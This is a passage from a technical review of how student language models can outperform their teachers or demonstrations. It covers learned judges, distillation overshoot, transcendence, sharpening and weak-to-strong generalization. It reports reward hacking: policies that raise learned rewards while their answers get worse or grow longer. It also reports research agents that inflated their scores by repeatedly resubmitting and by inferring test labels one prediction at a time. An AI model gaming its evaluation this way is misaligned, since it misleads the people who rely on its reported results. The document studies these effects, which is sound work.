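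In one worked example, the question was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". An exact copy of the reference scored 0.69, a reworded correct sentence −1.34, a correct answer that first spelled out the word −6.48, and wrong answers between −9.5 and −10.9. In a second example, the task was to summarise the novel *Dune* in one witty sentence. A witty summary with entirely different wording scored −6.92, above a near-copy of the reference with factual errors (−7.71), so the judge measures more than shared wording. In both examples, though, the exact copy scored highest, far above the correct answer that spelled out the word and the differently worded witty summary.

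For reinforcement learning, Dou and colleagues assembled 1.25 million questions, each with one reference answer, and used POLAR's score to reward students' answers. They also fine-tuned the same students on the reference answers. The table gives the students' average scores over 20 benchmarks, with the 7-billion-parameter judge supplying the reward in reinforcement learning.

| Student | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with POLAR |
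|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

The gain over copying is large and appears in all three students, but resemblance to the reference accounts for only part of it. When Dou and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the same human rankings, with no reference answers and no POLAR pre-training, InternLM3-8B scored 59.73, about half of the full improvement. Adding references raised the score to 60.76, and adding pre-training raised it to 63.18. They tested a judge trained without the human rankings only on predicting preferences, not in reinforcement learning, so their results don't isolate how much similarity alone contributes to the gain. The 1.8-billion-parameter version of that judge predicted preferences correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 74.0% after fine-tuning.

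For each question, Dou and colleagues drew one of four models at random (GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3) to write the reference, according to their appendix on training data. They give no benchmark scores for these models, so the results cannot show whether any student outperformed the models that wrote its references. The increase from 56.44 to 63.18 is a gain over direct copying, but all four models may still outperform the student.

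### Why reinforcement learning can beat copying the same data

The gain over copying is puzzling because a reward model trained on a dataset holds no more information than the dataset does, and sampling from the student adds none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine this puzzle for models trained on people's preferences. They prove that if the policy and the reward model are equally expressive, fitting the policy directly to the data leads to the same optimum as training it with a learned reward.

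Swamy and colleagues find most support for the explanation that, for many tasks, a rule that recognises a good answer is much simpler than a policy that produces one. A limited dataset is therefore enough to learn the rule fairly accurately. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas direct fitting has to search among all policies, including many that fit the data equally well but perform worse on new questions. When they reduced the task to writing two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to check, the advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared.

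The same reasoning plausibly extends to demonstrations. POLAR only has to compare an answer with a reference it is given, whereas a student fine-tuned on the references has to learn to write them unaided. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the student already had. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests, InternLM3-8B's score fell from 13.67 to 5.77 after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 39.75 with POLAR. But an easily learned checking rule only explains how a student can learn more from its examples than one trained to copy them. If the rule measures closeness to the examples, a student that satisfies it perfectly gains no further reward by improving on them.

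### Three other judges

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one language model both to answer questions and to act as the critic of its own answers. Their method, RARO, shows the critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and the critic reasons before it picks one or declares a tie. On the mathematics tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so declaring a tie has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of identifying the expert is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. In an earlier design, the critic classified one answer at a time. A perfect policy would have reduced that critic to random guessing, making the reward noisy.

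RARO asks the critic to choose the better answer but rewards it for choosing the expert's. These objectives conflict if the policy's answers are better than the expert's. If a poem were recognisably better than the human original, the critic could easily attribute it to the model and earn its full reward by choosing the weaker poem. Training would eventually remove the policy's incentive to write better poems than the expert.

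The critic compares only final answers, so the policy can develop whatever reasoning leads to expert-like answers. Copying demonstrations cannot teach this reasoning if they contain only answers. On Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four numbers to make 24, RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with a limit of 4,096. Supervised fine-tuning stayed at 40.7% regardless of the limit.

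In Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the critic scores the tokens of the reasoning itself. The method, R-AIRL, labels expert reasoning as good, along with any student reasoning that reaches the same final answer as the expert. It labels student reasoning that reaches a different answer as bad, as well as expert solutions with errors deliberately inserted. If all the student's reasoning were labelled bad, the critic could use style to separate it from the expert's.

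Fanconi and colleagues describe this as learning without an external verifier, but when the expert's answers are correct, checking agreement with them is the same as checking against an answer key. Adding this check raised a 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 31% to 56%. When the critic scored only the end of the reasoning, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of student and dataset, though some of the gains were smaller than the margin of error. Reinforcement learning with a real verifier beat R-AIRL in all nine.

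PARED also uses information from outside the demonstrations, because a separate 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, supplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The discriminator learns how the demonstrations combine these scores with topic and length. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 demonstrations for adult and child users, then fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on them. With another model as judge, the fine-tuned model beat the original in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training with PARED raised this win rate to 85.8%. Training the fine-tuned model on only the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered the rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, so for this model the demonstrations added useful information about how to weigh the features.

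The order was reversed for a Gemma student, where maximising the two quality scores directly gave a win rate of 75.9% and PARED gave 61.8%. Closer matching also doesn't explain PARED's best result, because when training began from the fine-tuned student, the distance between its features and those of the demonstrations increased.

The next table compares typical results with the demonstrator's level. For RARO's poems, the figures are win rates against the human poem, and for PARED, against the untrained student.

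| Method and task | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned judge | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO, Countdown, 1.5B student | 40.7% | 54.4% | 100% |
| RARO, DeepMath, 7B student | 42.3% | 57.5% | 100% |
| RARO, poetry, 7B student | 5.9% | 25.0% | 50% would be parity |
| R-AIRL, GSM8K, 7B student | 70.1% | 85.8% | 100% |
| PARED, adult and child users, 3B student | 79.0% | 85.8% | No score in the main results |

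The demonstrations score 100% because of how the datasets were made, so no student can exceed its demonstrator on these tasks. Cai and colleagues discarded every Countdown puzzle that GPT-5, the demonstrator, could not solve. For DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems, the demonstrations are the correct answers. For GSM8K, the student is marked against the answers in the human-written solutions.

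Poetry is the only task in the table where a student could have beaten the demonstrator and was compared with it. The demonstrators were poets published by the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 judged the poems. RARO's win rate was four times that of supervised fine-tuning, but the human poem still won most comparisons. Using the critic to select the best of several attempts raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath to 68.4%, but its win rate in poetry remained at 25.0%. The student described in the first section, which was trained on GPT-5-Chat's answers with a discriminator, came closer to its demonstrator, with about the same average score.

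### Higher rewards without better answers

A policy can also raise a learned reward without improving. Fanconi and colleagues observed this most often when the critic scored every token of the reasoning. The critic's mistakes then affect many separate rewards. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, the reward for a 7-billion-parameter student rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, the same student reached 38.4% with token-by-token scoring, compared with 70.1% from supervised fine-tuning.

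Falling discriminator accuracy is equally ambiguous, because it can mean either that the policy has become like the expert or that the discriminator has become worse at telling them apart. Cai and colleagues saw the latter when they trained the critic only on recent answers. The policy cycled through a set of tricks, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them, and the critic ended up rating the answers as ties. They prevented this by drawing half of the critic's examples from a store of all past answers.

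PARED provides the clearest case of a judge that scores a policy above its demonstrator. Wiliński and colleagues trained the discriminator once, froze it, and then optimised the fine-tuned student against it. The discriminator's weight on length was positive for both audiences, so longer answers tended to earn more reward. The student's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the student's answer above a demonstration in about 92% of random pairings. Over the same training, the student's win rate against the original model fell from 79.0% to 58.1%.

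Retraining the discriminator on the student's recent answers kept the average length near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the discriminator's inputs, the frozen version also worked well, with a win rate of 83.7%, compared with 84.6% for the retrained version.

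## Can a student trained only to match its teacher still beat it?

A student trained only to match its teacher can outperform it. This happens either when training stops while the student still differs from the teacher in a way that improves its performance, or when the student has learned to match the teacher but then chooses its answers differently, for instance by always giving the most probable one.

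### Beating the teacher partway through training

*Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) distilled large language models into small ones on tasks that take many steps. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, the model carries out instructions such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table. The students learned from their own attempts, and the only loss was the forward KL from the teacher's token probabilities.

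Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, completed 16.5% of 274 test tasks before distillation, and its 31-billion-parameter teacher completed 68.9%. During training the student's success rate rose to 82.8% then fell to 73.7% by the end. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern distillation overshoot. They also tested a 2-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 27-billion-parameter teacher and added simulations of online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). The table gives success rates in percent.

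| Task and student | Before | Best checkpoint | End of training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 16.5 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 68.9 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 11.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 27.3 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 7.9 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma | 22.6 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.1 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen | 6.1 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 42.4 |

The student's best checkpoint beat the teacher in five of the six settings, and its final checkpoint did in four. The best-checkpoint scores are somewhat inflated, because that checkpoint was chosen by its score on the test tasks. The Qwen student's two-point lead on the 180 ScienceWorld tasks could be luck, but the Gemma student's 14-point lead on ALFWorld is too large to be luck.

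### Repair and erosion

Zhong and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two effects of the same loss. Distillation improves the student's weak decisions by raising the probability of actions that are likely under the teacher. It also weakens good decisions, because forward KL lowers the probability of any action that is more likely under the student than under the teacher, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

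Both effects appear in the apple task. Within 15 updates, the Qwen student's probability of going to the microwave rose from about 0.0001 to 0.87. Its probability of then heating the apple fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave that action a probability of only 0.076. The gain in the first step outweighed the loss in the second, and the student began to complete the task.

Across all the ALFWorld tasks, the Qwen student's gains between update 5 and its peak at update 15 added up to 188.7 tasks, and its losses added up to 7.3. After the peak, it gained 85.7 tasks and lost 100.7. At their peaks, the Qwen and Gemma students each completed 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, while the teachers completed 16.0% (Qwen) and 4.7% (Gemma) of those tasks. The students also still completed more than 93% of the tasks that their teachers usually completed.

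To link erosion to the later losses, Zhong and colleagues took the 25 tasks that the Qwen student completed at its peak but not at the end. In each task, they found the action whose probability had fallen most. The teacher disfavoured that action in 92% of the tasks. Choosing the action after the fact makes such a link easy to find. The comparison with tasks that the student still completed at the end is more informative. The largest fall was typically sevenfold in those tasks and 41-fold in the lost ones.

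A model with two decisions shows how a student can pass its teacher while the loss falls steadily. Suppose a task succeeds only if two independent decisions are both right. The student gets decision $i$ right with probability $p_i$ and the teacher with probability $q_i$, so their success rates are $p_1p_2$ and $q_1q_2$. Under forward KL, the student's probabilities change at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\lambda_i\,p_i(1-p_i)(q_i-p_i),$$

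where $\lambda_i$ sets how fast training changes that decision. Each probability moves steadily toward the teacher's and never crosses it.

A teacher that is right 83% of the time on each of two decisions has a success rate of 68.9%. The student starts out right 99% of the time on the first decision and 10% on the second, for a success rate of 9.9%. With $\lambda_1=0.025$ and $\lambda_2=1$, its accuracy on the second decision rises almost to 83% while its accuracy on the first is still near 99%. Its success rate peaks at 82.0%, then falls to 68.9% as its accuracy on the first decision also approaches 83%.

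Zhong and colleagues chose the fortyfold difference in rates for illustration, but overshoot does not depend on it. With equal rates, the same starting point still gives a peak of about 74%, because the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ makes a nearly certain decision slow to change. In this model, though, the student's success rate can exceed the teacher's only if at least one of the student's two probabilities starts above the teacher's.

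This requirement may explain why some mathematics experiments show no overshoot, since a small model may have few strengths in mathematics that a larger one lacks. The students in *Solving Without Stopping* stayed below their teacher in every setting. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation also stayed below its teacher, which averaged 73.8% on six benchmarks. A modified method raised the student to 76.1%.

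### Keeping the gains takes outcome information

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is success-preserving on-policy distillation (SPOD), which switches off the teacher's signal for an action when the attempt succeeded and the teacher gives that action a lower probability than the student does. If the student's probability for such an action is below 0.5, an additional loss pushes it up.

The two parts work best together. Suppose that, in a one-decision model, the teacher gives a successful action a probability of 0.16. If the teacher's signal stays on, it works against the additional loss, and the student's probability for that action settles at 0.4, compared with 0.5 when the signal is off.

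Students trained with SPOD beat the teacher in all six settings, by 0.6 to 20.0 points. On ALFWorld, the Gemma student scored 88.9% and the Qwen student 91.0%. But SPOD also requires information about whether each attempt succeeded, which the teacher's probabilities don't provide, so these gains don't come from matching alone.

The Qwen results on ALFWorld show how much outcome information adds to distillation. Five distillation variants without it, including versions with a lower learning rate and reverse KL, scored between 74.1% and 82.8%, close to the teacher's 80.0%. GRPO, which rewarded success and used no teacher, reached 85.2%. SPOD reached 91.0% by combining the teacher's signal with outcome information.

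Even in ordinary distillation, a developer needs a measure of success to stop training when the student is at its best. In the two-decision model, the loss keeps falling after that point, so a developer who watched only the loss would train for too long.

### Born-again networks

Student networks outperformed their teachers before distillation was applied to language models. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained image classifiers, then trained new networks of the same design on their outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, four students misclassified 16.0% to 17.0% of test images, while their teachers misclassified 16.9% to 18.3%. Adding the true labels to the training signal made the students slightly worse. On the easier CIFAR-10, five of eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse.

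The teachers' answers were more accurate on the images these students trained on than on the test images. Furlanello and colleagues note that the teachers generally classified all their training images correctly, so a teacher's most probable answer on those images was the true label. On new images it was wrong about one time in six. The language models in the same work fitted their training text much less well, and their students improved only when the loss also included the true next word.

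Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested what happens when such a student copies its teacher more closely. They added synthetic images labelled by the teacher to the training set. The student then agreed with its teacher more often on test images, but its accuracy, which had been higher than the teacher's, fell toward the teacher's level, so its advantage had depended on imperfect copying. When the teacher was instead an average of three networks, and so better than any student trained alone, closer agreement slightly raised the student's accuracy.

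### Dropping random errors

A perfect copy can also beat its target if it chooses answers differently. Language models usually have a temperature setting $\tau$, which changes the probabilities from which they sample:

$$\pi_\tau(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and lower values shift them toward the most probable answer. An exact copy of the target in the three-answer example behaves as follows:

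| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since A is correct, the copy's score rises from 60% to 100%. On a second question, the target has the same probabilities but B is correct. The target scores 30% there, and a copy that always gives the likeliest answer scores 0%. On a test that mixes the two kinds of question, the low temperature raises the score only if A is correct on more than three-sevenths of the questions.

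The improvement comes from sampling the student at a low temperature, not from anything it learned beyond its target. A teacher model would improve in the same way, so a fair comparison uses the same temperature for both. When the target is a crowd of people, though, there is no temperature setting to lower, so the student has a real advantage.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyse this case. They define transcendence as a model scoring higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data. If $k$ experts answer every question equally often, a perfect copy of their pooled answers scores

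$$J(\pi)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k J(\pi_i)\;\le\;\max_i J(\pi_i),$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest member. Under this assumption, copying at a temperature of 1 never achieves transcendence. A low temperature achieves it exactly when the most probable answers score higher than the best expert.

Suppose five experts each know a different fifth of a subject and guess among four answers on the rest. Each expert scores 40%, and so does a student that matches their pooled answers. On every question, the correct answer has a pooled probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer has 0.2, so if the student gives the most likely answer, as it does at low temperature, it is always right. If the four experts who don't know the answer share one misconception instead of guessing, that wrong answer has a probability of 0.8. Each expert then scores 20%, and the low-temperature student scores zero.

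### Chess models and the case that failed

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training three chess models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the website Lichess between players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. Each model learned to predict the next character in a text record of moves and results, without receiving the board position or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

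At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though neither surpassed its training players at a temperature of 1. For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated winning chances rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. That fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

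The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less varied data. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1500. They hypothesize that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes.

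The hypothesis is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for it. Moves can vary because a position has several good options, so varied moves do not show that players' errors are independent. None of the models clearly exceeded 1500, so a limit on what such a small network can learn from text could also explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

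### Selecting and combining expertise

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform every contributor to its training data. One is removing random errors, which they call skill denoising. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, so no model could know the facts beforehand.

In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. A model trained on their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

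Skill selection relies on experts writing more about what they know. Let $r_a(x)$ be expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote. For a copy of two experts to outperform both, Abreu and colleagues prove that it must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0.$$

For example, suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. Each writes 90% of the text in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test drawn equally from both fields, each expert scores 50%, while a student that exactly matches the combined text scores 90%, even at a temperature of 1. The student beats both experts but only equals its target, the combined text.

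In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, selection was almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own topics. Unlike denoising, selection can give the right answer even when most people share a misconception, if those people seldom write about the subject.

Skill generalization means answering questions that no contributor could answer. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts known to different experts. A 1-billion-parameter model answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Its accuracy rose to more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The training text contained no answers to these questions, so matching the text did not determine the model's answers, and the gain came from how the network generalizes.

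### Sharpening

A model can also train on its own most probable answers, with no teacher or outcome check. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. Sharpening adds no information to the model, but it can still help because computing the probability of a given answer is easy, while finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard.

Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always find the most probable complete answer. Suppose an answer begins with "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4. Three equally likely continuations follow "so", and only one follows "thus". The token-by-token method picks "so" and ends with an answer of probability 0.2, missing the "thus" answer, which has probability 0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that this method always finds the most probable answer if that answer has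 a probability above one half.

Their simplest training method samples many answers to each question, keeps the one to which the original model gives the highest probability, and fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept. An alternative uses reinforcement learning, with the original model as the anchor and its own log-probability as the reward. The closed-form optimum for reward maximisation with an anchor then becomes

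$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, this squares the probabilities, just as a temperature of 0.5 does. In the running example, it would raise A's probability from 0.60 to 0.78.

In Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the model chose among 50 samples per question. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, rose by 19% on MATH (a set of competition problems), 12% on a logic test and 2% on school mathematics. These are relative gains over the original model's token-by-token answers. The estimates are favourable because Huang and colleagues picked combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

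The method requires the best answer to be among the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples required grows in proportion to the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most probable answer. Sharpening also failed in some of their tests, either because the original model was too poor for its probabilities to indicate quality or because the most probable answers were short and lacked enough reasoning.

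Later work finds both large gains and the same dependence on the original model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that sharpened sampling from an untuned model performed about as well as reinforcement learning on single attempts. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that faithful sharpening helps only when the model is already reasonably good at the task. Mild sharpening increased the chance of solving a problem in several attempts, but strong sharpening reduced it because the attempts became more alike.

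### Which errors remain

Giving the most likely answer corrects an error only if the correct answer is already more probable than every wrong one. The correct answer doesn't need a majority, as the five experts show. This works for slips, guesses and blunders that vary from one person or attempt to the next, but not for misconceptions that most contributors share, biases that always point the same way, or problems that the target almost never solves. A more capable student may fail to reproduce some of a weaker teacher's systematic errors, but that depends on how the student learns, not on its temperature.

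A model's most likely answer is often wrong on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a study in which a model's most common answer was wrong on 26% of questions in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and 73% of questions in the harder AIME 2024 competition.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, training on it makes matters worse. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model samples several answers to each question and is rewarded for agreeing with the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start toward 1, whether or not it is correct. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. Encouraging exploration doesn't fix this if it treats all answers alike. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026)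 proves that such exploration preserves the order of the answers' probabilities, so a wrong answer that starts as the most likely remains the most likely.

Pooling different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that on HELM, a large collection of tests, two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but it was not possible to tell which one from the votes alone.

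## When does a strong model outperform the weak model whose labels it learns?

A strong model outperforms its weak teacher when it learns the teacher's correct labels more readily than the teacher's mistakes. This outcome, called weak-to-strong generalization, is common in tasks where the answer is a single label. The gain varies widely and shrinks if the student trains long enough to fit the mistakes too. The training is a form of distribution matching with the weak teacher as the target. The teacher's label is often a probability for each answer, and minimising the student's cross-entropy against those probabilities is equivalent to minimising the forward KL, because the two differ only by the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change.

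### The original experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used weak models as stand-ins for people who must supervise models more capable than themselves. A later section discusses the limits of this analogy. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on half of the data with correct labels and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could do, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of it on correct labels.

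They measure success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only equals its teacher has a PGR of 0. In almost every combination of task and model size, the student beat its teacher, but by very different margins:

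| Task | What the model predicts | Gap recovered by plain training | What increased it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Yes or no | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | An auxiliary confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | From near zero to over 40% | A chain of models of increasing size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers |

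Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less in chess, where the smallest teachers produced almost no gain. Burns and colleagues therefore had each model label data for a slightly larger one, which helped in chess but did not improve reward modelling.

The poor result on reward modelling matters because reward models supply the scores when developers train assistants by reinforcement learning. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment as well brought it to 30–40%, but finding that moment required correct labels. Burns and colleagues do not establish why reward modelling was so much harder than the benchmarks.

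### The confidence loss

The largest improvement came from letting the student disagree with its teacher. For a yes-or-no question, let $f$ be the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ the weak teacher's, and $\hat f$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The auxiliary confidence loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f),$$

where CE is cross-entropy. This is the same as training the student toward the single target $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f$. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

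Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0, or "no". Ordinary training would pull the student toward 0.7. With $\alpha=0.75$, the target is $0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0=0.175$, so the student becomes slightly more confident in "no". When the student is undecided, its rounded answers don't consistently favor "yes" or "no", so the teacher's label has more influence.

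With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. Part of the target is the student's own predictions, so the gain doesn't come from matching the teacher alone. The method also relies on knowing that the two answers are equally common, because it sets the rounding threshold so that half of the examples in each batch count as "yes".

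### AI agents on the same problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report the largest PGR so far, from a 2026 experiment at Anthropic. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned from the labels of one with 0.5 billion to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97.

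Most of the successful methods draw on the student's own predictions or internal activity. One with a PGR of 0.78 estimates how reliable each weak label is, then combines it with the untrained student's opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being the better one, the weak label favours B, and weak labels of this kind are right 70% of the time. The probability that A is better is then

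$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}=0.63,$$

so the method overrules the weak label. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the student's internal activity that distinguishes better replies from worse ones, and trusts weak labels more where they agree with it. It then rewards the student for giving confident answers that don't change when the two replies swap places.

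One method that stayed close to plain matching still reached 0.68. It trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. So the order of the training data can greatly affect the student even when the labels stay the same.

These scores are probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Tests on new data are better evidence. The best method also worked on judging mathematics and code, with only its settings retuned. Another method failed on code, where the student's untrained predictions were poor. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained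 half a point, which was within the noise.

### Labels and long answers

These experiments all test whether a student can choose a label or, in chess, a single move. Even in Wen and colleagues' mathematics and coding tasks, the student judges whether a given solution is correct and never writes one. The methods depend on this limited choice. With two possible labels, rejecting the teacher's answer leaves only one alternative, and the student can check whether its choice stays the same when the order changes. But a student that rejects a weak teacher's 1,000-token proof still has to find a correct one. Burns and colleagues note that their way of setting the threshold is practical only when there are few possible labels, and they list complicated generative tasks as future work.

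A better judge could still help a model write better answers if its scores were used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues did not test this, and they ask whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay reliable during that training. Their doubt is reasonable, since policies trained against a frozen PARED discriminator earned higher rewards while their answers got worse. A later section covers another approach to long answers, which transfers the change that training made in a weak model instead of the weak model's labels.

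### The gain as a projection

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student must improve by at least as much as it disagrees with its teacher. They consider tasks where the answer is a number, and measure the distance between two predictors by their average squared difference:

$$d(a,b)=\mathbb E_x\big[(a(x)-b(x))^2\big].$$

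Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the weak teacher, and $\mathcal C$ the set of predictors that the student can learn. The student $s$ is the member of $\mathcal C$ closest to the teacher. The theorem requires that $\mathcal C$ contain the truth and that it be convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Convexity holds, for instance, when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. Then

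$$d(s,f)\;\le\;d(g,f)-d(s,g).$$

The last term, the student's disagreement with its teacher, is the misfit.

The proof is geometric. The student is the projection of the teacher onto $\mathcal C$, the point where a perpendicular dropped from the teacher meets the set. Consider moving from $s$ a small fraction $t$ of the way toward $f$. Because $\mathcal C$ is convex and contains both points, every point on the way belongs to it, so none can be closer to $g$ than $s$ is:

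$$d(s,g)\;\le\;d\big(s+t(f-s),\,g\big)=d(s,g)+2t\,\mathbb E[(s-g)(f-s)]+t^2d(f,s).$$

Subtracting $d(s,g)$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero shows that $\mathbb E[(s-g)(f-s)]\ge0$. In the triangle formed by teacher, student and truth, the angle at the student is therefore at least a right angle. Expanding the teacher's error gives

$$d(g,f)=d(g,s)+d(s,f)+2\,\mathbb E[(s-g)(f-s)]\;\ge\;d(g,s)+d(s,f),$$

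which is the theorem. When $\mathcal C$ is flat, like a plane, the angle is exactly a right angle, and the result is Pythagoras's theorem.

For example, suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can learn only straight lines. The teacher's curve has a squared error of 0.30, of which 0.20 comes from its wrong slope and 0.10 from a wiggle around that slope. The student fits the best straight line to the teacher's curve, so it drops the wiggle and keeps the wrong slope. Its misfit to the teacher is 0.10, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which is exactly the student's error. A student trained on correct labels would have no error, so the PGR, measured in errors, is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30, or one third.

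The student in this example gains because it cannot copy its teacher exactly, even when it gets the highest reward it can. The argument for the cap assumes an exact copy. If the student could also learn wiggles, it would fit the teacher perfectly, so the misfit would be zero and its error would be 0.30.

### When the student's class misses the truth

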